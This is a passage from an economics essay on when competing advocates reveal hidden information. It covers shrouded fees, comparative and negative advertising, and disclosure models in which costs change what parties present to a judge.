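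The good seller would gain if his rival's customers knew the truth. He earns 0.4 per customer in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and he would earn 1 if everyone knew that the other product was worthless. He doesn't tell them because, although the sellers' interests are opposed, the model gives them no shared evidence that he could use to prove it. In an earlier version, *Competition over Cursed Consumers* (2018), Ispano and Schwardmann let sellers advertise each other's quality and found that the good seller always wants to do so if advertising is cheap enough. Unlike the hotel guest, who stays where she is, a customer who learns the truth in this market buys from the seller who told her. Exposure leads her to the right product but doesn't give her a low price.

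An additional competitor helps customers only if he sells a good product. Ispano and Schwardmann's earlier version shows that with two good sellers, everyone buys a good product at a price of zero. With only one good seller and two or more worthless products, the worthless products sell for zero. If only 20 per cent of customers are naive, the good seller then charges 1 and leaves the naive customers to his rivals, so those customers always choose a worthless product.

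### Evidence from auctions and ticket sales

Sellers can profit from charges that buyers overlook. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, used field and natural experiments in online auctions to test how the size and disclosure of shipping charges affected revenue. Sellers earned more when they raised a hidden shipping charge, while those with a low charge earned more by disclosing it. Changes in the number of bidders did not explain these results.

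Field experiments in the working-paper version of *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression* suggest that bidders overlooked the postage charge and would have responded to it if somebody had pointed it out, as the fourth premise of the theorem requires. How the price was divided between the item and its postage affected revenue when part of the price was hidden, but not when the experimenters displayed every part. This makes it less likely that bidders simply treat postage as a separate expense even when they know what it is.

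The largest experiment took place at StubHub, an online marketplace where people resell tickets. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the behaviour of several million visitors. Since January 2014, StubHub had included its fees, about 15 per cent of the ticket price, in the first price visitors saw. For about ten days in August 2015, it instead showed a random half of its American visitors prices without fees until they reached the checkout.

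Blake and colleagues report that visitors who saw the fees late were 14 per cent more likely to buy and spent about 21 per cent more. They also chose more expensive seats, which accounted for at least 28 per cent of the additional revenue. Many left when they saw the full price, but too few to cancel the effect. The late display also affected experienced customers, but less strongly. An earlier StubHub experiment, run in 2012, varied the display by event instead of by visitor and gave similar results.

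After the 2015 experiment, StubHub moved the fees to the checkout for everyone. It had shown full prices upfront for more than a year and a half, and it now knew what this cost. The experiment may even understate that cost, because it compared people who had already come to the site. Someone choosing between marketplaces might have seen $115 at StubHub and $100 at a competitor that added the same fee later. She would not have learned about the competitor's fee from StubHub's upfront price.

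Hidden fees don't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues contrast their results with a study of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema, which concealed a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. Hiding the surcharge led more customers to begin a purchase, but more also gave up when they saw the full price, and the two effects cancelled out. Both studies show how much a firm may gain from hiding its own fees, which it weighs against the benefits of telling customers the truth. Neither tested whether a firm would reveal another firm's fees.

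### Who might still reveal a hidden fee

Even a firm with lower costs than its rivals will educate customers only if it can't use that advantage more profitably by hiding fees itself. Suppose that the rival in the hotel example could supply a room for $85. It could educate the guests and win them with an offer of $89 for everything, earning $4 on each. But it would earn $14 on each if it left them ignorant, charged $79 for the room and collected $20 for the extras.

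Heidhues and colleagues identify firms in this position, including some that are efficient but bad at hiding fees. Suppose guests can't avoid the hidden fee. One hotel can supply a room for $90 but hide only $5, while its competitors have costs of $100 and can hide $20. The competitors can lower their visible price to $80 without losing money, but the efficient hotel can only go down to $85, so it loses the guests as long as fees stay hidden. If it reveals the fees, it can sell rooms for just under $100 and earn almost $10 on each.

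Another kind of firm specialises in the better product. Suppose one bank can provide a debit card for 6, while its competitors need 10, and it has only 5 per cent of the credit card customers. Hidden charges earn it 3 for every naive customer in the market. If it reveals the charges, all these customers want a debit card, and it can sell them one for just under 10 and earn almost 4. A bank with a third of the credit card customers earns 20 from hidden charges and would keep quiet even if it could make debit cards for nothing. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that this is why Vanguard, which specialises in low-fee investment funds that track the market, makes some effort to educate investors. If reaching a few customers is cheap but reaching many is expensive, such a firm will educate only a few.

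An outside party that educates customers has no profits from hidden fees to protect. Gabaix and Laibson mention consumer magazines, but note that non-profit publishers may lack money and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Governments can instead require firms to display the full price. In January 2019, after a demand from the European Commission, Airbnb began including cleaning fees in the prices it showed to users in the European Union.

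Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026), in *Cleanin' It Up*, tracked how London hosts responded through 2018 and 2019. Hosts who had relied more on guests from the European Union lowered their cleaning fees by about 65 pence, or 1 to 1.5 per cent of the average fee, relative to other hosts. About 27 per cent of listings had never carried a cleaning fee, and many of these now looked cheaper relative to their competitors. Prices rose by 6 to 7 per cent more for the quarter of listings whose relative price improved most than for the rest. Hosts in New York, where the fees remained hidden, made no such adjustment.

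Tran and colleagues think that some hosts, like guests, had overlooked their competitors' fees. These hosts had the most to gain from exposing the fees, but they may not have known about them. In that case, the theorem's second premise, that every advocate knows the facts, failed along with the first. Once these hosts found out about the fees, they kept part of the benefit by raising their own prices.

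Since 12 May 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. The rule does not limit the fees themselves. The agency argued that hidden fees harm customers and undercut honest businesses. Consumers' Checkbook checked the websites of the five largest American hotel companies and found that all of them displayed total prices (*New Federal Rule Bans Hidden Fees for Hotels and Tickets*, 2026).

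StubHub was slower to change. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), it agreed to pay $10 million to customers who bought tickets in the first three days after the rule took effect, to settle allegations that it had advertised prices without mandatory fees.

The rule covers charges that nobody can avoid. Sellers may still leave optional add-ons out of the advertised price if they disclose them before the final payment page. A hotel must include a compulsory resort fee in its room rate, but it can leave out parking and room service, the kind of charges Gabaix and Laibson used to illustrate the curse of debiasing. They doubted that a regulator could do much better in some markets. A printer manufacturer could print the cost of a page on the box, but a bank account gives access to thousands of services with separate fees, so no single figure summarises what a customer will pay.

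## Comparative and negative advertising

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a hotel gains nothing by exposing a rival's charges, because the rival's guests don't switch hotels. But firms sometimes pay to point out a competitor's faults. In the early 2000s, the makers of the painkillers Advil and Aleve named Tylenol, the market leader, in television advertisements every month for almost five years.

The profit from an attack like this depends on where the competitor's customers go. Suppose two ferry companies serve an island, and one can prove that the other skips its safety drills. If there is no other way to cross and 1,000 passengers a month leave the careless company, they all switch to the company that exposed it.

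If there is also a third ferry company and a bridge, 300 of the 1,000 passengers switch to the company that ran the advertisements, 400 switch to the third company and 300 drive. The news also makes people nervous about ferries in general, so each of the two safe companies loses 200 of its existing passengers to the bridge. Overall, the advertiser gains 100 passengers, and the third company gains 200 without paying for any advertisements.

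In general, an attack pays if

*m*(*dn* − *l*) > *k*,

where *n* is the number of customers the target loses, *d* is the share of them who come to the attacker, *l* is the number of its own customers the attacker loses, *m* is its profit per customer and *k* is the cost of the campaign. If each passenger brings in $10, the ferry company can spend up to $1,000 a month on its advertisements. Both safe companies would rather the other paid for them. If the news frightened away 400 of each company's passengers instead of 200, the attacker would lose money even if advertising were free.

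### A product that does not suit everyone

A small firm may gain by advertising facts about a large competitor that the large firm would rather leave out, as Anderson and Renault (2009), in *Comparative advertising*, show. These facts concern how well a product suits a particular customer. In their model, a customer who buys product *i* gets

*q* − *p* + *r*,

where *q* is the product's quality, *p* is its price and *r* is her personal match with it. Everyone knows the qualities and sees the prices. The match is zero on average, and a customer learns her own only if somebody advertises the product's features. The two firms first decide what to advertise, which costs nothing and has to be true, and then set their prices. Every customer buys one product or the other.

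Suppose the products are two mattresses that cost nothing to make, and the leading one is worth $270 more to the average customer. Depending on how a person sleeps, either mattress can be worth up to $50 more or less to her than to the average customer, with all amounts in that range equally likely.

| What customers know | Leading maker's price | Weaker maker's price | Weaker maker's share of sales |
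|---|---|---|---|
| Neither match | $270 | $0 | 0% |
| Their match with one mattress | $220 | $0 | 0% |
| Both matches | $230 | $20 | 8% |

If customers don't know how well either mattress suits them, they all think the leading one is worth $270 more, so its maker can charge $270 and sell to everyone. If the weaker maker describes only his own mattress, some customers discover that it suits them unusually well, and the leading maker cuts his price to $220 to keep everyone. But if customers know how well both mattresses suit them, some find that the weaker one suits them up to $100 better than the leading one. The leading maker would have to charge only $170 to be sure of keeping them. He earns more by charging $230 and losing 8 per cent of customers.

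The leading maker therefore never describes his own mattress, and the weaker maker can sell nothing unless he describes both. Customers learn everything if the law allows him to mention his competitor, and nothing if it forbids him to. Allowing it makes the average customer about $41 better off, mainly because of the lower price. The weaker maker earns $1.60 per customer in the market, while the leading maker loses $58. The total for customers and makers falls by almost $16 per customer because some people now buy a cheaper mattress that is worth much less to them.

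Scepticism would not have helped these customers, because a soft mattress suits only some people and a maker's silence about softness therefore does not suggest a flaw. Unravelling requires a feature such as durability, where all customers agree on what is better. Anderson and Renault find that when customers reason correctly about silence, firms generally prove this kind of quality themselves, so a competitor's comparison adds little. The competitor is useful when it provides information that customers could not have inferred.

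He is also unnecessary if the two mattresses are almost equally good. Customers who didn't know which mattress suited them would buy the cheaper one, and competition would push both prices close to zero. Once customers know, each maker can charge about $50, so both makers describe their own mattresses without prompting.

Anderson and Renault conclude that comparative advertising helps customers, but this depends on a large enough quality gap between the firms. In their example where a few customers have very strong tastes, comparative advertising leaves customers worse off over a middle range of quality gaps than if the weaker firm could describe only its own product. At the bottom of this range, the comparison nearly doubles the weaker firm's profit, and the gain could cover the cost of a real campaign.

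### Facts that neither firm wants to advertise

Even direct competitors may profit from the same customers' mistake. Suppose customers believe one car is faster and another more comfortable, and will pay $1,000 above cost for the one they prefer. Both manufacturers have a test report showing that the cars are nearly identical. If either published it, customers would choose on price alone and the profit would disappear.

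*Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes* (Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues, 2022) examines two firms that can each publish a report on both products, covering two features of each. If publishing is free and customers draw the right conclusions from silence, customers learn all the facts. If customers are naive, some facts may stay hidden even when publishing is free. The leading firm keeps quiet when the products are too similar, and the trailing firm keeps quiet when it has no feature in which it is relatively strong. Customers remain uninformed when both firms keep quiet.

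The difficulty arises because the firms can change their prices after the facts come out, whereas the advocates in Milgrom and Roberts's theorem care only about the decision itself. In *Horizontal Product Differentiation* (Janssen and Teteryatnikova, 2016), firms can describe each other's products and must announce their prices at the same time. Full revelation is then generically the only equilibrium outcome. A firm that discloses information does not have to worry that its competitor will respond with a lower price.

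Two firms' interests are more clearly opposed when the advertising concerns a single fact about quality. In Emons and Fluet's *Noncomparative versus Comparative Advertising as a Quality Signal*, a comparison concerns the difference in quality between two products, and the firms never both advertise it. We would expect this if the difference can favour only one of them.

### Comparisons that a competitor can take to court

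Anderson and Renault assume that advertisements are true. Barigozzi, Garella and Peitz (2009), in *With a Little Help from My Enemy*, ask why customers should believe advertisements. An established firm sells a product of known quality, and a new firm claims that its own is at least as good, which customers can't check. Good and bad products cost the same to make, so neither a high price nor an expensive campaign that makes no specific claim would convince customers, since a firm with a bad product could gain just as much by doing the same.

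A comparison, by contrast, gives the established firm the right to sue. Suppose the new firm will earn an extra $10 million if customers believe its claim, but must pay $15 million in damages and legal costs if a court finds the claim false. A firm that knows its product is worse sees an 80 per cent chance that its competitor will discover this and sue. Its expected cost is $12 million, so it does not make the claim. A firm that is 90 per cent sure its product is good expects to pay only $1.2 million, so it makes the claim. If damages and legal costs came to $5 million, both firms would make the claim and customers would learn nothing from it.

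Barigozzi and colleagues find two kinds of equilibrium in which comparisons are informative. In one, the established firm sues only if its own tests suggest the comparison is false. In the other, it sues over every comparison, and customers infer that a firm must have a strong case if it makes one knowing it will be sued.

The competitor in this model never has to address the customers. His readiness to challenge a rival's claim makes that claim believable, whereas in the mattress example he gives customers evidence they would otherwise lack. He is willing to bring a challenge because he receives the damages. The argument assumes that the court always discovers the true quality. The argument also applies to claims that mention no competitor, if a firm, a consumer association or a public authority is equally likely to challenge them.

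American law gives competitors a strong reason to sue. Barigozzi and colleagues describe a 1986 case in which U-Haul accused Jartran, another do-it-yourself moving company, of making false comparisons in violation of the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising. The court awarded U-Haul $40 million, half of it as punishment. Proving that an advertisement has misled anyone is generally difficult, so courts presumed that a false advertisement had done so if the advertiser had spent a substantial amount on it.

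The Federal Trade Commission has encouraged comparative advertising since 1979. In its policy statement, which Anderson and Renault quote, it described truthful and non-deceptive comparisons as a source of important information and expected them to improve products and lower prices. In many European Union countries, even mentioning a competitor's brand was illegal until the late 1990s. A 1997 directive permitted comparisons that were not misleading, but Barigozzi and colleagues report that member states' laws were not harmonised until April 2000. The two systems now apply a similar basic test of truth. Under the older European bans, a firm could prove facts only about its own product, and in the mattress example that restriction is enough to keep customers ignorant.

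A comparative ad can be true and still be selective. Anderson and Renault mention that the sandwich chain Subway advertised its food as healthier than McDonald's, while Quiznos, another chain, attacked Subway for skimping on meat and cheese. A customer who saw only one campaign would have learned about health or portions, but not both.

### The painkiller campaigns

In *Push-Me Pull-You*, Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) measured how much harm attacks did and who benefited from them, using data on six American brands of non-prescription painkiller from March 2001 to December 2005. Liaukonyte, one of the researchers, watched more than 4,000 television advertisements and recorded which competitors each one named. The researchers matched these records with monthly spending on each advertisement and with sales.

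The six brands spent about $1.26 billion on television advertising, including $483 million on comparisons. About two thirds of that $483 million paid for attacks on Tylenol. Aleve spent 76 per cent of its budget on comparisons, while Tylenol spent only 19 per cent. This broadly fits Anderson and Renault's prediction that weaker firms attack the leader, although Tylenol also attacked its competitors and the smallest brands attacked relatively little. Motrin never attacked Tylenol, which had the same owner, and Bayer never attacked Aleve, which also shared its owner.

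Anderson and colleagues inferred how customers responded from the brands' ad spending, rather than observing it directly. They assumed that each brand advertised until the last dollar it spent brought in exactly one dollar. They divided the return on a comparative ad into two parts, the benefit of praising one's own brand and the benefit of damaging the competitor's.

In their main estimates, a dollar spent on a comparison did as much for the attacker's own image as 66 cents of ordinary advertising, so the other 34 cents had to come from damaging the target. That damage must be large, because the attacker gains only a small part of what the target loses. For example, they estimated that if Advil lost 100 customers, about 15 would go to Tylenol. For two brands of equal size that compete this closely, an attack has to do about $2.27 of damage to bring in 34 cents.

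| Attacker | Target | Target's loss from one more dollar of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advil | Tylenol | $1.91 |
| Aleve | Tylenol | $2.11 |
| Tylenol | Aleve | $3.60 |
| Tylenol | Bayer | $1.31 |
| Bayer | Tylenol | $4.99 |

Brands also gained from attacks between their rivals. When Aleve spent another dollar attacking Tylenol, Advil earned an extra 33 cents. When Advil spent another dollar attacking Aleve, Motrin gained 48 cents and Tylenol 37. Most of the other estimated effects on bystanders were also positive, although two were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. These gains were much smaller than the targets' losses.

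Brands attacked Tylenol instead of waiting for others to do it, probably because most of the return on an attacker's last advertising dollar came from praising itself, a benefit it did not share with anyone. An advertisement that only exposed a competitor's flaw would have returned far less.

Anderson and colleagues also simulated a ban on naming competitors in ads. Total advertising fell, prices and sales hardly changed, and every brand's profit rose. Tylenol, the main target of such ads, gained almost $2 million a month. Each brand found it profitable to attack, but all of them would have earned more if none had.

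The damage estimates depend on the assumption that the brands spent their money optimally. The study also treats advertising as changing how good a brand seems, whether or not it tells customers anything true. It therefore shows who gained from the attacks, but not whether the attacks helped customers choose better painkillers.

### A third candidate

In an election, a candidate has another reason to hesitate before criticising an opponent, because voters may think less of a candidate who does so. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) shows why this matters more with three candidates.

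Suppose two candidates have 100 supporters each. Each supporter would rate the candidates equally, except that she adds between 0 and 10 points to her favourite's rating, with all values equally likely. The second candidate attacks the first. The attack lowers every voter's rating of the first candidate by 3 points and of the second by 1 point.

If these are the only two candidates, the target falls 2 points behind the attacker. The 20 supporters who preferred the target by less than 2 points switch, so the attack succeeds. If there is a third candidate, he is now 3 points ahead of the target and 1 point ahead of the attacker, and he takes 30 supporters from the target and 10 from the attacker. The attacker loses votes even though he harmed the target three times as much as himself.

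Galasso and colleagues tested this during the 2015 election for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town in southern Italy where the incumbent faced two main challengers. Volunteers for one challenger, Armando Lamberti, went door to door in the three weeks before the vote. The researchers randomly divided the town's 55 electoral precincts into three groups. The volunteers delivered a positive message in the first group and a message attacking the incumbent in the second, and did not visit the third.

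The attack raised the vote share of the other challenger, who had taken no part in it, by 3.7 percentage points, or about 13 per cent of his average share. The effect was measured in real votes, but in only 55 precincts and one election, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The researchers then invented an election for mayor and showed survey respondents a video from each candidate. The candidates had similar backgrounds and no ideological differences, so respondents had no reason to vote tactically. When one challenger attacked the incumbent instead of promoting himself, support for the third candidate rose by 17.1 percentage points. The attack had little effect on the incumbent's support, but the attacker lost a good deal of his. Respondents thought him less cooperative, more extreme and less likely to lead a successful government. When there were only two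 candidates, attacking still hurt the attacker, but less.

If bystanders gain this much, candidates in crowded elections should attack one another less. Galasso and colleagues cite Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, who found that American primaries with more than two candidates had fewer negative advertisements than those with two. Candidates can also leave attacks to independent groups, whose attacks other studies have found to provoke less backlash.

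### Two rivals and many

Two firms that share a fixed number of customers at fixed prices have exactly opposed interests, because every customer who leaves one goes to the other. The mattress makers come close, although they can change their prices. Two candidates also come close if voters who turn against one still vote. In an early experiment cited by Galasso and colleagues, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that negative advertisements reduced intentions to vote by 5 per cent, but a later review of many studies found no clear effect on turnout.

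With more rivals, a firm or candidate that reveals a competitor's flaw may receive only a small part of the benefit. Anderson and colleagues estimate that if 100 customers left Tylenol, only about 12 would switch to Advil, Aleve or Bayer. The rest would choose another brand or a generic, or buy no painkiller.

Generic painkillers show how a useful fact can go unadvertised even when some sellers would gain from advertising it. A pack of Tylenol that lasted about three days cost $2.15 on average, and a generic with the same active ingredient cost $1.17. For Advil the prices were $1.60 and $0.66. The big brands had no reason to point out that generics offered the same active ingredient for less. The makers of generics did, but they ran no comparative advertisements, perhaps because any maker that paid for a campaign would have helped all the others too.

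## When evidence is costly or not shared

Milgrom and Roberts's theorem assumes that every advocate knows the facts and can prove them at no cost. In a lawsuit, though, each side may have hired its own laboratory, one side may have no results at all, and presenting a result means paying lawyers and expert witnesses. Under these conditions, adding a second advocate can make the judge's decisions worse, even if the two advocates want opposite outcomes.

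### Two parties with separate evidence

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines senders who each have their own evidence or none. Suppose that pollution in a well has cost its owner $100,000, and a judge must decide whether a nearby factory is responsible. She initially puts the chance at 50 per cent. She awards the owner a share of his loss equal to her final estimate of that chance, so he gets $70,000 if her estimate is 70 per cent.

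Each side has an 80 per cent chance of getting a result from its own laboratory, and it can present or hide any result it gets. A side without a result can't prove that it has none. The results are independent, meaning that if the judge already knew whether the factory was responsible, seeing one result wouldn't help her predict the other. The probabilities below come from an example by Kartik and colleagues.

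| Laboratory result | Chance if factory is responsible | Chance if it is not | Judge's estimate if she sees only this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive against factory | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Suggestive against factory | 49% | 21% | 70% |
| Suggestive for factory | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| Conclusive for factory | 0% | 30% | 0% |

The judge is Bayesian, which means that she draws the correct inference from everything she sees, including silence. She doesn't assume the worst of a silent party, because he may have nothing to show. If the owner is the only party and stays silent, her estimate is

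[(1 − *p*)*π* + *pFm*] / [(1 − *p*) + *pF*],

where *p* is the chance that he has a result, *π* is her initial estimate, *F* is the chance that a result is one he would hide, and *m* is the average estimate that the hidden results would support. If he hides the two results that favour the factory, *F* is one half and *m* is 21 per cent, so his silence lowers her estimate from 50 to 30.7 per cent.

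When presenting evidence is free, the owner presents any result that supports an estimate above 30.7 per cent, his disclosure threshold, and hides the others. If presenting a result costs him *c*, he presents it only if it would bring an award at least *c* higher than the award for silence.

### How each side expects the other's evidence to move the judge

To decide whether to hide a result, the owner has to predict how the factory's evidence will change the judge's estimate. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a general result about such predictions in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. Suppose Anne thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the factory is responsible, while Bob thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. They agree that a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

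Bob's estimate will rise to 63 per cent if the test incriminates the factory and fall to 10 per cent if the test clears it. Bob expects his estimate to average 30 per cent, the same as it is now. Anne thinks an incriminating result is more likely than Bob does, so she expects his estimate to average 43 per cent. She would expect 54 per cent if the test were right 90 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent if it were perfect. Each expects evidence to bring the other's estimate closer to their own, and better evidence to bring it closer still. Kartik and colleagues call this "information validates the prior".

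When presenting evidence is free, an owner whose result is exactly at the threshold agrees with the estimate the judge would form if he stayed silent. He therefore has no reason to expect the factory's evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average, so his threshold is the same whether or not the factory takes part. The factory's threshold doesn't depend on the owner either, so neither party makes the other more forthcoming. The judge is still better off with both parties because she gets a second set of evidence.

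### A cost of presenting evidence

Suppose presenting a result costs $36,000. If the owner is the only party, he still presents a suggestive result against the factory, because doing so brings him $70,000 minus the cost, or $34,000, while silence would bring him $30,700.

Now the factory can present evidence too. An owner with a suggestive result thinks the factory is more likely to be responsible than the judge would think after his silence, so he expects the factory's response to raise her estimate on average. If he stays silent, there is a 7 per cent chance that the factory will prove its innocence and he will get nothing. Otherwise, its failure to do so raises the judge's estimate from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent. On average, silence brings him about $34,100, so he hides the result.

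The margin is only about $100, but it grows once the judge realizes that the owner may be withholding a result against the factory, because she then treats his silence less harshly. The factory reasons the same way, and in the unique equilibrium each side presents only conclusive evidence. With amounts in thousands of dollars, the judge's expected squared error rises from 1,864 with the owner alone to 1,900 with both parties.

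Economists call disclosures substitutes when more disclosure by one sender leads another to disclose less. Kartik and colleagues show that a cost of presenting evidence always makes disclosures substitutes in their model, whether the senders want the same decision or opposite ones. Opposed senders disclose less even though neither can rely on the other to make its case. The decision-maker gains the second sender's evidence but loses some of the first sender's, and may end up better or worse informed.

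So cheaper evidence doesn't always help. If the cost rises from $36,000 to $38,000, there is an equilibrium in which the factory presents nothing and the owner presents both results against it, and the judge's error falls back to 1,864. A disinterested source can also do harm, because the owner may disclose less if the judge can get a little independent information for free. The judge may therefore prefer to give up that information in advance.

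### What happens to a naive judge

The judge in this example interprets silence correctly, so the harm doesn't come from naivety. A naive judge would award $50,000 after silence, and at a cost of $36,000 the owner would present only conclusive evidence whether or not the factory took part. Adding the factory therefore gives her its conclusive evidence without losing any of the owner's. Her expected squared error falls from 2,200 to 1,900, the same as the Bayesian judge's, because 50 per cent happens to be the right estimate when both sides are silent.

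But adding a competing advocate can also increase a naive judge's error. Suppose that presenting a result costs $19,800 and that the factory has only a 20 per cent chance of holding one. Without the factory, the owner would present a suggestive result, since it raises his award by $20,000. If the factory takes part, there is a 1.8 per cent chance that it will prove its innocence and make his evidence worthless. His expected gain falls to $19,640, less than the cost of presenting the result, so he hides it. The naive judge's error rises from 2,088 to 2,125, because the factory has evidence too rarely to make up for what the owner now withholds.

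### A cost of hiding evidence

Hiding evidence can also be expensive. In January 2015 the American road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

Suppose the well owner faces an expected penalty of $10,000 if he hides a result. His result supports an estimate of 30 per cent, and after his silence the judge's estimate would be 40 per cent. If he is the only party, he gets $30,000 whether he presents the result or hides it. If the judge will also see an independent test that is right 80 per cent of the time, he expects that, if he hides his result, the test will bring her estimate down towards his own, to about 36.5 per cent. Hiding the result would then bring him $26,500 after the penalty, which is less than $30,000, so he presents it.

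When hiding evidence is costly, disclosures are complements, meaning that the more one sender reveals, the more the other does. Kartik and colleagues find that the judge always gains from another sender in this case. They suggest that this applies where the law imposes a duty to disclose, as it does on prosecutors and financial advisers. They also suggest that costs of presenting evidence are likely to matter more in litigation and in corporate reports that competitors can read.

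These effects depend on the assumption that a sender's payoff rises in proportion to the judge's estimate. With some other payoffs, disclosures can become complements when disclosing is costly, or substitutes when hiding is costly. The finding that adding a sender changes nothing when messages are free needs only the weaker assumption that each sender always prefers a higher estimate or always prefers a lower one.

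### A single fact that some advocates cannot prove

In the well case, the parties had different evidence. *Strategic Information Revelation when Experts Compete to Influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2011) models a case where every informed expert knows the same fact, but any expert may be uninformed. Because of this uncertainty, a judge may do best with experts who share the same extreme goal.

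For example, suppose again that the harm is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100, and that each party has a 50 per cent chance of holding free proof of the exact amount. A Bayesian judge who hears only the claimant awards 41 if the claimant is silent, and the claimant proves any harm above 41 if he can.

If the respondent also takes part, his silence suggests that the harm is large, which makes the claimant's silence less suspicious. The judge awards 50 when both are silent, so the claimant no longer proves harms between 41 and 50. If a second claimant takes part instead, silence from both claimants is more suspicious than silence from one. The judge then awards 33 when both are silent, so both claimants disclose more.

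| Who informs the judge | Bayesian judge's expected squared error | Naive judge's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One claimant | 572 | 625 |
| Claimant and respondent | 417 | 417 |
| Two claimants | 370 | 521 |

The Bayesian judge does best with two claimants because she can learn about small harms from their silence. The naive judge always awards 50 after silence, so she does best with opposed parties, since she learns about small harms only when someone shows them to her. Bhattacharya and Mukherjee's case for like-minded experts therefore doesn't extend to the naive judge.

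Bhattacharya and Mukherjee also found that the judge can be worse off when an expert becomes more likely to be informed. According to Kartik and colleagues, adding an expert in that model can harm the judge only if experts want something other than the highest or lowest possible decision, like the business partner who wanted an award of 60.

### Paying to prove a shared fact

*Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) assumes that two opposed parties both know the fact, but each has to pay to prove it. Suppose proving the exact harm costs either party 10. If a Bayesian judge hears only the claimant, he proves any harm above 20 and otherwise stays silent. She awards 10 after silence, and her award is off by 1 on average. Also hearing the respondent makes her award no more accurate, because the parties then leave some other range of the same width unproved, such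 as 40 to 60.

Adding the respondent makes a naive judge much more accurate. With only the claimant, she awards 50 whenever the harm is 60 or less, and is off by 13 on average. With both parties, only harms between 40 and 60 go unproved, and her average error falls to 1.

Adding an opponent can even make the Bayesian judge less accurate. In another of Emons and Fluet's examples, the respondent has to pay 20 to prove the harm, while the claimant either can prove it for free or can't afford to prove it at all. If the respondent is the only party, the judge awards 80 when he stays silent, so he proves any harm below 60. If there is also a claimant, who has free proof nine times out of ten, the judge reasons that the claimant would probably have proved a large harm, so she awards only 37 when both stay silent. The respondent then proves only harms below 17. The judge's expected squared error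 rises from 53 to 111, mainly because of cases in which the harm is large and the claimant can't prove it.

In the same situation, adding the claimant reduces the naive judge's error from 443 to 68. Her error is then smaller than the Bayesian judge's because she awards 50 after silence no matter who takes part, so the respondent still has a reason to prove harms below 30. In the published version of the paper, Emons and Fluet (2019) note that a decision maker can gain by committing in advance to a decision that will not be the best one when the time comes. The naive judge is in effect committed to awarding 50 after silence, although she does not do this deliberately and 50 is not the best default.

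A Bayesian judge who can't commit to an award in advance may still be able to refuse to hear one of the parties. Emons and Fluet consider a case in which small harms are much more common than large ones and each party can prove the harm at a cost of 10. If the judge hears both parties, she awards 5 when neither proves the harm, and the respondent never gains by proving it. The claimant proves harms above 15, which leaves about 39 per cent of cases unproved. If the judge refuses to hear the claimant, she awards about 90 unless the respondent proves that the harm is smaller. He does so whenever it is below about 80, which leaves 11 per cent of cases unproved. Her expected squared error is less than half what it is when she hears both.

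Refusing to hear the claimant puts the burden of proof on the respondent, but only because the judge changes what she awards when she receives no evidence. A naive judge would not change that award, so she has no reason to exclude either party. As long as the parties are opposed and know the same fact, one proves harms well above that award and the other proves harms well below it. Neither discourages the other from presenting evidence, so a second party can only add to the evidence a naive judge receives.

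### Contests with many competitors

*Competition, Comparative Performance, and Market Transparency* (Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone, 2012) studies a market that rewards the top performers, where firms may have information about their own performance. In this setting, more competition usually makes disclosure less likely.

An extra competitor can discourage disclosure. Suppose an investment fund had a mediocre year. If it publishes its return, it will lose 10 clients who would otherwise assume it had done better. But the fund with the best published return will attract 100 new clients, and the mediocre return has a 30 per cent chance of beating any one competitor, including the chance that the competitor publishes nothing. Against one competitor, the fund expects to gain 30 clients by publishing and lose 10. Against two, its chance of winning falls to 9 per cent. It would then expect to gain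 only 9 clients and lose 10, so it doesn't publish.

Kartik and colleagues interpret the model of Carlin and colleagues as one in which hiding information has a cost that falls as other senders disclose more. In the contest, a fund that does not disclose gives up its chance of the prize, and that chance is worth less when more funds disclose. An earlier version, *Competing for Attention in Financial Markets*, finds that transparency is lowest when competition is perfect. However, Davies (2013), in *Essays in Finance*, gives a numerical example in which firms also compete for customers, and disclosure first rises and then falls as the number of firms grows.

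### Advocates who choose what evidence to produce

So far, each advocate has had only the evidence he happened to hold. Competition looks more favourable when advocates can order any test they like for free, as in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016).

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the chance of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible can choose a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, since half of them are guilty. If a defence lawyer can also order a test, he chooses one that separates the innocent from the guilty among those 60, and convictions fall to 30. The prosecutor can't undo this. In every equilibrium in which neither lawyer chooses his test at random, the judge learns who is guilty.

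The difference comes from the freedom to add any information at no cost. The well owner in the pollution case lacked this freedom because he had at most one laboratory result and had to pay to present it. If he could have run any test for free, he would have had better evidence than a suggestive result.

Whether the parties' evidence is independent matters less. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, require senders to run independent tests and assume that one sender's gain is always another's loss. They find that the receiver almost always learns the truth. Under a mild condition, a version of this result holds even if each sender has only one kind of test, provided he can repeat it as often as he likes, as a drug company might repeat a clinical trial. But if the available tests are very limited, competition can leave the receiver with less information than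 she would have without it.

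## Adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding in law

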